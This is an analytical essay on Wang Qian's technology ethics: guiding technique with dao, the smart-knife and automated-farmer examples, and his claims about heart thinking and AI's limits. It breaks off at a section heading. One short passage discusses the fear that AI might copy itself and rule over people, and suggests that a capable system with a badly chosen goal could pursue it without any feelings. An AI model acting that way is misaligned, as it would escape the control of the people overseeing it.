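# Wang Qian's philosophy of technology and technology ethics

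## Wang Qian's career, books and basic concepts

Wang Qian (王前, born 1950) is a Chinese philosopher of technology at Dalian University of Technology, in north-east China. He uses concepts from classical Chinese philosophy, above all *dao* (道, literally "road"), to judge whether people should build a technology and how they should use it. The university lists 179 papers under his name, on subjects ranging from Confucian habits of thought to artificial intelligence.

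The problem behind most of this work is that engineers' ability to do something does not settle whether anyone should do it. In *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development* (2026), Wang and his Dalian colleague Zhang Wei complain that many people now assume society should try to bring about whatever AI can do. They point to office workers who lose their jobs and struggle to find others, teenagers who rely too heavily on AI, and people who cannot keep up with each new generation of devices. These harms can all occur when the technology works exactly as its makers intended, so a test of whether it works would not detect them. Wang wants a test that would, and the principles that he and Zhang apply to AI come largely from his older books about technology in general.

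### Dialectics of nature and the north-eastern school

Chinese philosophy of technology grew out of a Marxist field called "dialectics of nature" (自然辩证法), named after an unfinished manuscript by Friedrich Engels. In China the phrase refers to both a doctrine and an academic subject. *The Chinese Context and Future Directions in Philosophy of Engineering* (Li, Wang Dazhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the doctrine as a systematic view of the relations between human societies and their environment that keeps philosophy close to empirical studies of science and engineering. The academic subject is roughly what an English-speaking university would call philosophy of science and technology. Li Bocong, a philosopher of engineering, enrolled in it under the old name as a postgraduate in 1978, and the journal that published Wang Qian's 2026 article is still called the *Journal of Dialectics of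 Nature*.

In *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, Liu (2026) dates the beginning of the field in China to June 1956, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research group for it. A journal followed in October. In early 1957 the journal published two short pieces on method in technology, one by Qian Xuesen, the founder of engineering cybernetics, and one by Chen Changshu, whom Liu calls the founder of Chinese philosophy of technology. Early work stayed close to engineering practice. In 1960 a group at Harbin Institute of Technology published an essay on the contradictions inside a modular machine tool. Mao Zedong took a keen interest in it, and the Party journal *Red Flag* reprinted it. Philosophers of technology did not hold their first national conference until 1985.

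The "north-eastern school" grew out of this, as a community of researchers at Northeastern University in Shenyang, Harbin Institute of Technology and Dalian University of Technology. Its members started from "artificial nature", the part of nature that people have remade, and made technological innovation their main theme. In 1993 Northeastern opened a doctoral programme with philosophy of technology as a main research direction. Wang comes from Shenyang, and the editor's biography in Wang's *Chinese Philosophy of Technology* lists a doctorate from Northeastern and a chair at Dalian, so he belongs to the school through both his training and his post. He also helped produce the discipline's yearbook for 2010 and 2011, *2010/2011年卷中国技术哲学研究年鉴* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2012).

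Wang's *Cultural Constraints on Technological Modernization* (技术现代化的文化制约) came out in 2002 in the first set of Northeastern's doctoral series. Liu counts five of the ten volumes in that set as dealing with innovation. Wang's book is about how culture affects a country trying to modernize its technology. About half of the later volumes introduced foreign thinkers and schools to Chinese readers, while Wang turned to the Chinese classics.

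He kept the school's habits in doing so. In *On the Features and Values of Chen Changshu's Thought*, Wang (2016) praises Chen for analysing what technologies do and what they are worth, where others analysed concepts and structures, and for attending to the organic connections among the elements of technical activity. Much the same description would fit Wang, but the likeness alone doesn't show whether he learned this approach from Chen or recognised in Chen what he already believed. The Marxism also remains. Wang and Zhang (2026) still cite historical materialism for the view that labour is part of what makes people human.

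Wang is not the centre of the discipline, though. Liu names him once, as the author of the 2002 volume, and says the field has recently moved towards studies of intelligent machines and a return to Marx's own texts.

### The books

Wang's next book, *An Outline History of Chinese Science and Technology Ethics* (中国科技伦理史纲, 2006), supplied the historical material. Wang and Zhang draw on it to contrast Daoists, who wanted technical activity to follow nature and thought mainly about people's relation to the natural world, with Confucians, who thought about social relations and wanted human conduct to accord with the way of heaven.

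*Between Dao and Ji* (“道”“技”之间, 2009) turned that history into a philosophy of technology. Wang's later uses of the story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose work goes beyond skill, draw on this book. So does his central principle of "guiding shu with dao", which means that dao must steer and limit technique. Wang also discusses the many classical authors who attacked "strange skills and wicked craft" (奇技淫巧), inventions they thought clever and harmful.

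People have to carry out such a principle, and *General Theory of Technology Ethics* (技术伦理通论, 2011) added an explanation of how conscience and outside supervision have to work together. *The Meaning of Vitality* (生机的意蕴, 2017) set out a philosophy of organism, in which people, artefacts and societies are wholes with organically connected parts. In *The Intellectual Features and Cultural Backgrounds of Modern Environmental Ethics in China*, Wang (2018) described Chinese environmental ethics as developing into an ethics with the character of that philosophy, able to meet the demands of "responsible innovation", the practice of dealing with a technology's risks while its makers are still developing it. Wang then devoted a book to responsible innovation, *The Theory and Practice of Responsible Innovation* (负责任创新的理论与实践, 2019), with the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey.

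The only English-language book in the sequence is an anthology, *Chinese Philosophy of Technology* (Wang, 2020). It has fourteen chapters in two parts, "Classical Readings" and "Contemporary Work", and an annotated bibliography. Some contributors revised and translated papers they had first published in Chinese, while others wrote in English for the book. According to Dalian University of Technology's *The English Book Edited by Prof. Wang Qian Is Published Worldwide* (2020), it was the first volume in Springer's series on the philosophy of engineering and technology to give a systematic introduction to Chinese work with its own character. The university also credited the book with laying a solid foundation for a Chinese "discourse system" in the subject, but that is a large claim for a 234-page book, and universities tend to praise their own professors' work. The volume is a good introduction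 to the field for readers without Chinese, but it is less useful as an introduction to Wang's own thought because most of it presents other people's ideas.

By then Wang's attention had shifted to organism, intuition and machines, the main subjects of the papers that Dalian University of Technology lists for 2018 to 2021. One title asks whether AI will ever think with the heart. Wang brings these interests together in *On "Heart": From Tradition to Modernity* (谈“心”, 2024), which is about the heart-mind (*xin*, 心), the capacity for holistic and moral thinking that he contrasts with rule-following "brain" work. He argues for combining intuition with logic.

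### Four classical words

Wang's vocabulary rests on four words, all of them much older than any discipline called philosophy of technology.

*Ji* (技) means skill, and the *Shuowen jiezi*, the oldest Chinese dictionary to analyse characters, defines it that way. *Hermeneutic Analysis of Ancient Chinese Conceptions of Technology* (Zeng and Liu, 2024) adds a second sense from the philosopher Xunzi, who used the word for the craftsman who has the skill. *Shu* (术) overlaps with *ji* but refers more to method, such as a tactic, a procedure or another way of reaching a result. A speaker in the *Strategies of the Warring States* boasts of having a *shu* for winning every battle. A *shu* can be written down and passed on, as with papermaking or printing, but the learner has to practise until it becomes a personal ability. Writers began to join the two characters in the Han dynasty, and the compound,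 *jishu*, is the modern Chinese word for technology.

*Qi* (器) is the thing itself, a vessel, utensil or tool. It is a different word from the better-known *qi* (气), which means breath or vital energy. The *Shuowen* explains the word by referring to dishes for food, and its meaning later expanded to cover furniture, weapons, musical instruments and machinery. Laozi, the reputed founder of Daoism, feared that too many such objects would upset the social order.

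*Dao* is harder to explain because philosophers extended its meaning so far. In the *Laozi*, it exists before heaven and earth and produces everything in them, but the word also refers to the regularities of nature and to rules of conduct. Modern scholars have often translated it with terms from European metaphysics, such as "logos" or "absolute spirit". Xu (2000), in *论作为道路与方法的庄子之“道”* ("On Zhuangzi's dao as road and method"), thinks that these translations hide some of the meaning while bringing out the rest. In the *Zhuangzi*, the other great Daoist classic, a person can have, attain or practise dao, and the word always keeps the image of a road that leads somewhere.

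Wang uses "dao" in a sense close to Xu's. Wang and Zhang begin with a walker, who has to choose a sensible route, and extend the idea to any activity, where a person has to choose sensible steps. When those steps are as reasonable and well adapted as they could be, the person has entered the realm of dao. This definition leaves out Laozi's account of the origin of the world. It is clearly useful for assessing a technology, since people can compare routes and argue about which is better. Still, Wang has chosen one of several classical meanings, and a reader attached to the metaphysical dao could fairly complain that he has kept the word but dropped much of its meaning.

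### Two pairs: dao with qi, dao with ji

The most famous classical statement about dao and artefacts (qi) is that what is above form is dao and what is below form is qi. It comes from a commentary attached to the *Book of Changes*, the ancient manual of divination. The line divides reality into a shapeless order and one that people can see and touch, and it gave modern Chinese its word for metaphysics. Later commentators argued about which order depends on the other. Zeng and Liu describe an early consensus that dao is the underlying reality and qi its useful expression. In the Tang dynasty, Cui Jing reversed this view. Cui held that an animal's body is the qi and the underlying reality, while its spirit is the dao and the function, so there would be no dao without the qi.

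The pair in the title of Wang's 2009 book comes from a different source, the story of Cook Ding in the *Zhuangzi*. Ding carves an ox before his lord, who marvels at his skill (ji). Ding answers that he loves dao, which goes beyond skill. When he started, he saw only whole oxen, and after three years he no longer did. Now he meets the animal with his spirit rather than his eyes and lets the blade follow the gaps that are already there. An ordinary cook needs a new knife every month and a good cook needs one every year, but Ding has used his for nineteen years on several thousand oxen, and its edge is as sharp as if it had just left the whetstone.

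Dao and qi are two kinds of being, so a philosopher who starts from them will want to know how the visible thing relates to the invisible order, whereas dao and ji are two levels at which a person can do the same job. The cook reaches dao by carving, without giving up skill. Wang Yubin objects in *“解牛”何以“好道”* ("How can 'carving an ox' be 'loving dao'?") that the story is about more than the relation of skill to dao. The cook is a lowly servant working at a sacrifice, and the dao he loves, on this interpretation, breaks free of political power and moral value. This is in tension with Wang Qian's fuller notion of dao, which includes morality.

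Wang's own usage is fairly consistent if ji and shu are treated as separate terms. The 2009 title pairs dao with ji, and Wang and Zhang return to that pair in 2026 when they discuss Cook Ding, who pursues the dao above ji. The guiding principle always uses shu, in the 2026 article, in Wang (2023), in *The Contemporary Cognitive Value of Differentiating Between “Heart” and “Brain”*, and in the title of a 2015 reply to a critic, Chen Yun, that Dalian University of Technology lists among his papers. The publisher's description of the 2020 anthology has "Dao" and "Technique", which could translate either word. In the 2023 and 2026 articles, the character qi appears only in ordinary compounds such as those for "implement" and "machine", never paired with dao. Wang does not explain the difference between ji and shu in either article, but the pattern suggests that he uses ji to describe what a practitioner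 achieves and shu where he wants something to keep a method in check.

Other philosophers have built on the older pair, qi and dao. In *Part 2. Modernity and Technological Consciousness*, from the book *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), Yuk Hui uses the history of the relation between the two to recover a "technological thinking" in Chinese philosophy, and then asks what happened to it when it met Western technological thinking. Hui's question is about a civilization, while the concept Wang pairs with dao suits the smaller, more practical question of whether a particular way of doing a job is good. It also directs attention to the activity before the object.

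This choice is limiting because the Cook Ding story is about a cook's skill with a knife and offers no direct guidance on the many modern devices that run without a skilled operator. Wang does write about artefacts as such, but he approaches them through the philosophy of organism, as in a 2015 paper with Yang Yang that Dalian University of Technology also lists.

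## How Wang judges a technology by its dao

An assessor can apply Wang's principle of guiding *shu* with *dao* by working through the questions that Wang and Zhang ask in their 2026 article on AI. Wang and Zhang move back and forth among these questions and do not number them, so the four steps below are a reconstruction.

1. See how well the operator, the tool and the object fit together.
2. Look at what the activity does to society, nature, morality, and people's health of body and mind.
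3. Ask whether anyone needs a machine to replace what people already do.
4. Permit the technology, limit it or refuse it.

### The cook, the knife and the ox

Cook Ding, the butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, is Wang's model of a good fit among operator, tool and object. The fit depends on all three, because the ox has gaps, the blade is thin enough to move in them, and Ding works attentively. Where bone and sinew knot together, he sees the difficulty, slows down and moves the knife very slightly until the meat drops away. His strokes keep time like a ceremonial dance. When he finishes, he stands and looks around, pleased with himself, then wipes the knife and puts it away.

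Wang calls the best fit of this kind "small dao" (小道). In the *Analects*, the phrase refers to minor pursuits that have something worth seeing in them but that a gentleman avoids for fear of getting stuck. *Driving Technology with Ethics* (Chen Wanqiu and Liu Zhijun, 2008) quotes the Confucian philosopher Zhu Xi, who counted farming, medicine and the crafts among these pursuits. Wang uses "small" to describe how much an assessor has looked at, not the rank of a trade, so a surgeon or a software engineer can have small dao as easily as a butcher.

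Because Ding reaches dao through his carving, he also illustrates the unity of dao and skill (道技合一). Hou Yude's *From Technics to Tao* (2022) describes how a person reaches dao through skill. A beginner learns the basic moves and practises until they are fluent. Eventually the skill becomes instinctive, and the craftsman has an insight that goes beyond the craft. Hou does not think fluency is enough, and gives the example of an oil seller in a Song-dynasty anecdote who pours superbly and credits practice. In Hou's view, he has not reached dao, because he shows no sign of wanting anything more than the skill.

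Hou adds that the feeling of having understood everything is largely subjective, and compares it to psychologist Abraham Maslow's "peak experiences." The feeling would be poor evidence for an assessor, because nobody else can inspect it and a craftsman could have it while doing harm. Wang mostly avoids this problem because he defines dao by how well things fit together. An outsider can check whether a butcher's blade is still sharp and how the work affects people elsewhere.

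### Looking beyond the job

Those wider effects belong to "great dao" (大道), the best way of doing something when society, nature, morality, and physical and mental health are all taken into account. Wang's 2009 book, *Between Dao and Ji*, has a slightly different list. *Dao, Technology, and Naturalness* (Li Hongwen, 2011) reports five harmonies from it: between operator and tool, within the operator's own body and mind, among the people involved, between the activity and society, and between the activity and nature. The newer list adds morality but has no separate item for relations among people, so an assessor could reasonably use both.

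A story from the Confucian philosopher Mencius, which Chen and Liu retell, illustrates the difference between small and great dao. A man named Bai Gui boasted that he controlled floods better than Yu, the legendary ruler who had tamed the rivers. Mencius replied that Yu had drained the water into the sea, while Bai Gui drained it into neighbouring states. In Wang's terms, Bai Gui's method had small dao because it worked for his own state, but it lacked great dao.

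Wang and Zhang think Ding easily passes the wider test because his work is good for body and mind, suits local conditions, costs little and protects the environment. The *Zhuangzi* clearly supports the point about health, since the story comes from its chapter on nourishing life. The environmental point is Wang and Zhang's own addition, because the ancient author was not comparing Ding's work with factory production.

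### The smart knife

Wang and Zhang make that comparison by imagining a "smart knife" that carves an ox faster and more cleanly than Ding. It detects the ox's whole structure, down to the finest seams in the bone, and cuts automatically with as little wear on the blade as possible. Anyone who judged only the carved ox would have to choose the machine.

Wang and Zhang object to what building and running the machine would involve. It would be very expensive to design and build. To keep it busy, people would have to bring cattle from many places to one slaughterhouse and then send the meat out again. It would use a lot of energy, and repairs would also be expensive. They doubt that it is reasonable to do all this when a person can already do the job well. They also value the work itself, which gives Ding pleasure and helps to keep him healthy.

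Much of this argument is about money, and it is easy to test with a short calculation. Wang and Zhang give no prices, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that a cook costs 200 yuan per ox, and that a machine costs 2,000,000 yuan to buy and 50 yuan per ox to run. If the machine carves *n* oxen before it wears out, each ox costs

50 + 2,000,000 / *n* yuan.

Over 10,000 oxen, the machine costs 250 yuan per ox, so the cook is cheaper. Over 40,000 oxen, it costs 100 yuan per ox, half the cook's price. The two cost the same at about 13,300 oxen. Transport raises the machine's cost, because processing more oxen means bringing them from farther away, but at 40,000 oxen it would have to add more than 100 yuan per ox to make the cook cheaper. The same calculation can include repairs and energy bills.

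So the cost objection holds for a village but not for a large enough slaughterhouse. Wang and Zhang's case must then rest on health, meaning and social effects, which remain as the business grows and in some cases get worse. At 40,000 oxen the machine costs 4,000,000 yuan, while cooks would have received 8,000,000 yuan for the same work. The owner or the customers gain 4,000,000 yuan and the cooks lose twice as much, so it matters a great deal whether the cooks can find other jobs.

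The argument from health supports protecting work like Ding's, but it applies much less to slaughtering in general, because Ding is a fictional master who loves what he does. Someone who makes the same cut all day on a production line may get little benefit from it and end up with a sore wrist. Wang and Zhang accept that people should use technology to escape heavy work that damages their health, so they should welcome a smart knife that took over such work. An assessor would therefore have to find out which kind of work the machine would replace.

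### The automated farmer

Wang and Zhang's other example, which depends less on money, is an imagined farmer who has handed every stage of cultivation to AI and now only presses switches, or does not even do that. They ask whether he is still really a farmer, whether this is the happiness he ought to pursue, and whether he will have to go to a gym to stay healthy. They answer that a suitable amount of farm work gives people fresh air, an active metabolism, closeness to nature, good spirits and a sense of achievement, and that AI cannot provide any of these.

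That last claim is too strong. A farmer with free afternoons can get plenty of fresh air by going for walks or growing roses. The sense of achievement is harder to replace, because a farmer grows food for other people, and running on a treadmill doesn't provide anything they need. I think this is the best part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on whether the word "farmer" still applies.

The word "suitable" shows that Wang and Zhang are not defending exhausting labour. Their example supports leaving the farmer some of the work, perhaps the part he likes, while machines do the rest. They do not discuss the people who buy the food. If full automation made food much cheaper, society would benefit, and great dao requires an assessor to count that benefit alongside the farmer's health.

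### Permit, limit or refuse

In both examples Wang and Zhang ask whether the replacement is needed, but they do not treat replacement as bad in itself. They think that in the great majority of cases it is good for AI to change or take over a natural human function, as when sensors sharpen perception. An assessor therefore needs a reason to object, and the verdict should depend on how serious that reason is.

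Their strictest rule is that society should ban an invention that restricts and harms people's nature, violates their dignity, and has bad effects on society and nature. It is unclear whether an invention must do all of these things or only one. The rule would ban very few inventions if all are required, but it would ban even cars if one is enough, since cars have bad effects on nature. A sensible interpretation is that serious harm to human nature or dignity justifies a ban, while more ordinary harms call for limits. Wang and Zhang's treatment of care robots for old people fits this interpretation. They do not reject the robots, but they do not want them to reduce old people's contact with others or give relatives and carers an excuse to neglect their duties.

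Wang and Zhang do not formally judge the smart knife or the automated farm, but judging by their questions, they almost certainly dislike both. By the steps above, a village with a good butcher has no reason to buy the knife. A large slaughterhouse with a high injury rate might have a very good reason, if the workers displaced by the knife could earn a living elsewhere. On the farm, an assessor could permit machines for the heaviest jobs and let the farmer decide about the others.

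### Who decides when the elements conflict

These verdicts depend on how much weight each element gets, and Wang gives no weights. Great dao means the arrangement that best coordinates everything involved, but cheaper meat may come with more lorries on the road, and fewer injuries may come with fewer jobs. Someone has to decide how to weigh these gains against the losses.

Confucian writers have a fuller account of what coordination involves. Wong (2011), in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*, treats harmony as a moral standard and distinguishes it from both complete agreement and unprincipled compromise. As in cooking or music, each element has to do its own job without overpowering the others, and people can settle what is right only in a concrete situation. This standard rules out an owner keeping the whole saving from the smart knife and leaving the cooks with nothing, because one element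 would then overpower the rest. Two fair-minded assessors could still disagree widely about how much cheap meat is worth the loss of a trade.

One traditional solution is to trust good people's judgement. Wong explains that Confucians concentrate more on acquiring virtue than on universal rules because they believe that virtuous people already know how to live. The history of technology is a reason for caution. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, prescribed death for anyone who unsettled the people with strange skills and devices. Chen and Liu, who take "guiding shu with dao" to mean that moral norms should constrain technology, conclude that the Confucian version of the principle helped technologies that mattered to the state and people's livelihoods, but restrained inventors and slowed technical progress as a whole. An official who bans a device in the name of dao may only be protecting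 the existing order.

Wang and Zhang point out that no single body rules on whether AI systems conform to human values, and that countries, regions and companies understand this requirement differently. They expect engineers, managers and officials to lean towards benefit, and humanities scholars and the public to lean towards virtue. Emphasis on benefit can hide moral problems, while people who emphasise virtue can miss the central issue in a technology they do not understand. Wang and Zhang therefore want engineers and ethicists to assess technologies together, rather than leave the decision to a sage. This is sensible, but it leaves out other people affected by a technology, such as a cook who is about to lose his job. They do want stakeholders to take part in supervision, which is a matter of review procedures, but they do not say who decides if people still disagree after discussion.

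After Chen Yun published a criticism of the principle, Wang defended it in *“以道驭术”的内涵与价值* ("The content and value of 'guiding shu with dao'"), a three-page reply published in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* in January 2015. The reply covers the meaning of *daode* (道德) in the principle, its relation to modern technology ethics, and how it differs from "lodging dao in shu" (寓道于术).

The first and last of these topics also affect who should judge a technology. *Daode* is the ordinary modern word for morality, but its two characters mean dao and virtue. If dao is simply morality, ethicists are the obvious judges, but if it is the best way of doing a job, a good butcher or engineer has at least as strong a claim. A practitioner who works well, as Ding does, could hope to find a dao lodged in technique, whereas a dao that guides technique may have to come from someone outside the trade. Great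 dao seems to need both kinds of judge, since Ding knows about oxen but has no special knowledge of the labour market.

### Li Hongwen and Yuk Hui

Li Hongwen and Yuk Hui use the same classical vocabulary for different purposes. Li Hongwen borrows Wang's small and great dao to criticise modern biotechnology, especially in medicine. In the *Zhuangzi*, Hundun is a ruler with no openings in his body. His friends repay his kindness by drilling one hole in him each day, and on the seventh day he dies. Li Hongwen thinks that embryo selection, artificial wombs and other techniques do similar violence to life. Li Hongwen also criticises biotechnology for alienation, in which people come to depend on the technology and companies use gene patents to turn living things into capital. Li Hongwen traces both problems to the separation of dao from skill and recommends reuniting them.

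Wang shares the remedy but is much less suspicious of intervention than Li Hongwen, who uses another story about an old gardener who waters his plot by hand. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, tells the gardener about the well-sweep, a counterweighted pole that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because he thinks that people with machines develop scheming "machine hearts" in which dao cannot stay. Li Hongwen finds this reason profound, but the well-sweep would probably do very well by Wang's test, since it is cheap, needs no fuel and leaves the gardener working outdoors. Li Hongwen also objects that antibiotics kill normal bacteria along with the harmful ones. That is a good reason to prescribe them carefully, but for an assessor using great dao, the health of a patient with a dangerous infection would surely count for more.

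In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, Hui and Gardels discuss "cosmotechnics", Hui's term for the way a worldview enters into technology. Hui argues that in Chinese thought, dao and *qi* (器, tools) form an inseparable unity, which shaped the morality and way of life of each period and both encouraged and restrained technical development. Hui, who is not trying to assess individual devices, wants to recover this way of thinking so that the world can have several technological futures instead of converging on a single Western one. Wang asks a narrower question, which an engineer or a regulator could try to answer this year. The two approaches can lead to different judgments of the same technology. Wang's assessor could approve a better 5G network and refuse a better algorithm for China's social credit system, whereas for Hui both would add to the single technological culture that he wants to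 escape.

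## Which human abilities Wang says AI cannot or should not replace

Wang defends human abilities partly by claiming that AI cannot have them and partly by claiming that AI should not take them over even if it can. He often makes both claims together, but they need different evidence. One good composition by a machine would refute the claim that AI cannot compose music, but a machine's skill with children would not refute the claim that children should spend time with adults. An assessor has to know which kind of claim a rule is based on, because a rule based on AI's incompetence becomes obsolete when AI improves.

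### Heart-mind and brain

Wang's argument that AI cannot replace some human abilities starts from two everyday Chinese phrases, *yongxin* (用心, "using the heart") and *dongnao* (动脑, "using the brain"). In his 2023 article, he explains that using the brain means reasoning by rules, as in solving an equation or applying a regulation. Using the heart means grasping a situation as a whole, from direct experience, and adapting to it. It joins knowledge with feeling and will. It also has a moral side, so Chinese speakers say a wicked person has a "black heart". For this sense of "heart", Wang quotes the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who said that the heart is not a lump of flesh and is present wherever there is perception.

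Wang admits that heart thinking can be loose and imprecise, while brain thinking is strict but can miss the whole. He gives the example of a community service centre that told someone in a vegetative state to appear in person for a disability certificate. The officials applied a rule without thinking about the person. The example shows that the distinction is useful without any neuroscience.

Wang's idioms are weaker evidence. He points out that nobody can replace "heart" with "brain" in a word like *tiexin* (贴心, "close to the heart", or considerate), but this is evidence of how Chinese speakers classify thinking, not of how thinking works. English speakers, for example, say they learn a poem "by heart" even though this means memorising it, which computers do perfectly.

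### The two hemispheres

Wang then links heart thinking and brain thinking to different parts of the brain. Citing the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's split-brain experiments, he assigns logic, mathematics and language to the left hemisphere, and images, imagination, intuition and creation to the right. He adds the limbic system, which he describes as bringing experience from the body, especially the internal organs, into thought. All three work together, but the left hemisphere leads in brain thinking, while the right hemisphere and the limbic system lead in heart thinking.

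The hemispheres do differ. *Hemispheric asymmetries in resting-state connectivity* (2025) found that many regions had stronger connections on one side, in two separate groups of 102 and 86 people. There is also some support for linking creativity to the right hemisphere. *The unity and diversity of verbal and visuospatial creativity* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies had linked visual and spatial creativity mainly to the right hemisphere, but verbal creativity to both. Wang's map may therefore fit visual and spatial creativity better than verbal creativity.

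Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013), in *An Evaluation of the Left-Brain vs. Right-Brain Hypothesis*, looked for "left-brained" and "right-brained" people in brain scans of 1,011 people aged 7 to 29. They divided the grey matter into 7,266 small regions and compared the connections within each hemisphere with their mirror images in the other. A left-brained person would have unusually strong left-sided connections throughout the brain, but they found that such connections occurred together only when they shared a region. Having one strongly left-sided network therefore did not make a person left-brained in general.

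This does not refute Wang directly, because he divides kinds of thinking, not kinds of people. It is more awkward for him that the left-sided hubs included parts of the default mode network, which is active when people's thoughts turn inward. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* (2026) describes how researchers have moved from looking for a single creative area to studying distributed networks, particularly how the default mode network interacts with the executive control network. So one of the main networks in creativity research leans towards the left hemisphere, which Wang reserves for logic.

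*Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* (Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) combined 36 brain-imaging studies in which 857 people did creative tasks. The active spots varied widely, but in 86% of the studies they belonged to a common circuit. This circuit was defined by its negative connection to the right frontal pole, at the very front of the right hemisphere, where activity tended to fall as activity in the circuit rose. Kutsche and colleagues suggest that the right frontal pole may suppress creativity, perhaps through self-censorship. They call this speculative, though patients with damage to the frontal pole did better than healthy people on one creative task. If they are correct, part of the right hemisphere has a critical function that Wang's map would place in the left.

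*Where in the brain is creativity?* (2024) rejects the idea of a creativity faculty located in the brain. Wang could drop his appeal to the brain's hemispheres without losing much, since his description of heart thinking doesn't depend on where it happens. His philosophy of organism, with its wholes and connected parts, also fits distributed networks better than a brain divided into two halves.

### System 1, System 2 and tacit skill

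In 2026, Wang and Zhang add a second comparison, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, as in recognising an angry face, while System 2 is slow and deliberate, as in long multiplication. Wang and Zhang match AI's algorithms, big data and large generative models with the left hemisphere and System 2, and human intuition and imagination with the right hemisphere, the limbic system and System 1.

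To support this, Wang cites a remark by Hon Hsiao-Wuen, then head of Microsoft Research Asia, that computers are the best left brain but have never developed the abilities of the right. Hon made the remark in 2016, ten years before Wang and Zhang used it again. He made a similar point in a talk at Tsinghua University, saying that people can produce new ideas and judgements without data. Yet in the same talk he showed How-Old, an application that guesses people's ages from photographs. People do that at a glance, so it belongs with System 1.

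Older AI programs fit System 2 better, because programmers wrote rules and the computer applied them one by one. A neural network learns from examples instead. Training adjusts its many numerical weights to improve its answers, so nobody has to write down what makes a face look forty. The trained network can classify a new face in a single pass, much as System 1 does. A language model that works through a problem in steps before answering looks more like System 2. Modern AI therefore resembles both systems in some ways, and the comparison can't show that AI is incapable of intuition.

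Kahneman's own theory makes the problem worse for Wang. He explained expert intuition largely as recognition acquired through long practice with good feedback, and neural networks are especially good at recognising patterns. Heart thinking is also not always fast. A daughter may think with her heart for weeks when deciding whether to move her father into a care home.

Wang and Zhang's best examples of intuition are senior technicians, whom they compare to Cook Ding. Some use their experience to quickly find why a complicated software system failed, while others sense what has gone wrong in a spacecraft, machine tool or robot. Wang and Zhang call this tacit knowledge, which people can grasp but can't put into words. They cite no study comparing these experts with AI. Their examples are believable, but a technician's inability to state a rule is an obstacle only to a programmer who needs one.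 A neural network could instead learn from records of thousands of faults. The technician probably has the greatest advantage with rare faults, which leave few records, or when somebody has to touch the machine and listen to it.

### Creativity, feeling and conscience

In 2023 Wang wrote that AI "at present" seemed to be mainly an artificial form of brain thinking. He added that it would not imagine or create on its own initiative, have intuitions, or develop a conscience. AI improved enormously over the next three years, but Wang became more confident about its limits. By 2026 he and Zhang held that AI cannot in principle replace the heart-mind's creative thinking.

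Even if AI did copy only the left hemisphere, engineers might still be able to build something else. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that the bottlenecks in AI can be solved in principle. They appeal to functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does, and to multiple realisability, the idea that different materials can produce the same mental state. On this view, human evolution was one way to produce intuition, and there may be others. However, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma also deny that systems like ChatGPT could ever amount to general intelligence.

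A more direct test of imagination is to look at what AI produces. Anyone would call a mathematician imaginative for proving a theorem with a construction no specialist had thought of, and it would be unfair to judge a machine's proof by a different standard.

Choosing a good experiment also seems to need intuition, and researchers can check a machine's choices by running the experiments.

If a machine did well, Wang could reply that people had set the problem, so the AI did not create anything on its own initiative. But that would reduce his claim about ability to one about who chooses the problem, and many human inventors also work on problems their employers choose.

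Zhang Liang and Yu Quanlin (2024), in *机器无心人有心* ("Machines have no heart, but people do"), locate the difference between minds and machines in subjective experience. This is a better place for it than creativity, because even a very inventive machine might feel nothing. In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗?* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?"), the legal scholar Ye Liangfang argues that AI isn't a proper object of punishment because it can't suffer from it. The same reasoning applies to conscience. An AI system might give excellent moral advice but feel no guilt when the advice does harm, and a patient it had harmed would still need a person or a company to hold responsible. This part of Wang's argument doesn't depend on how inventive AI is, although nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything.

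### Fear of rule by AI

Wang and Zhang use the same argument to dismiss the fear that AI will become conscious, copy itself and eventually rule over people. They think people who worry about this do not understand how AI works and have turned it into a kind of god.

Wang and Zhang dismiss the fear of AI too quickly, even if AI has no heart-mind. A program can pursue a goal or copy its own files without feelings, just as a chess program can beat its opponent without wanting anything. AI's lack of a conscience is also hardly reassuring, since conscience helps restrain powerful people. Wang and Zhang have an answer to the story in which a machine wakes up and resents its makers, but not to the more ordinary danger of a very capable system with a badly chosen goal.

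They do worry about another way of losing control, in which people who live in a completely automated environment may be unable to change it, even if it is damaging justice, nature or culture. They also observe that AI often works as a "black box" and that its effects are harder to predict than those of older technologies. These concerns are hard to reconcile with their confidence about AI rule, because people who can neither understand a system nor manage without it have already lost much of their control over it.

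### Work and unused abilities

Wang and Zhang argue that AI should not take over everything it can do. They borrow the phrase "the human use of human beings" from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who used it in the 1950s. They imagine a future in which society provides for everyone and nobody has to work, and they reject it because work, besides producing goods, lets people create and share value, pass on their culture and develop their abilities.

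This is a good reason to give people something useful to do, but a weaker reason to preserve jobs. It would be odd to call a retired teacher who looks after her grandchildren less human because she has no job. Losing a wage is also a serious problem, but a pension can solve it without giving anyone work.

Wang and Zhang also want to protect people's "natural nature" (自然本性). The term covers the senses, emotions, actions and relationships that people must keep to survive and develop, not a primitive way of life. They fear that an ability will decline irreversibly when AI replaces too much of it, and so gradually that people notice too late. They point to children who look at phones and televisions for hours and need glasses at an early age, though television is not AI. They also expect people who rely too heavily on computers to think more rigidly and obey algorithms more readily. They cite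 no study for either claim.

Cheng and Yu (2026), in *AI时代人机关系的演化和心智重塑* ("The evolution of human–machine relations and the reshaping of the mind in the AI era"), argue that AI can extend some mental functions and shrink others. They use the theory of distributed cognition, which treats thinking as something people and their tools do together. They give a theoretical reason to expect some decline but don't measure any.

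To show that decline is irreversible, researchers would have to test people's ability before and after they use AI, then take the AI away and see whether the ability returns. A driver who gets lost without satellite navigation may need only a week to relearn the roads. Wang and Zhang's point about noticing the decline too late is a good reason to run such tests early.

### Robots, doctors and direct contact

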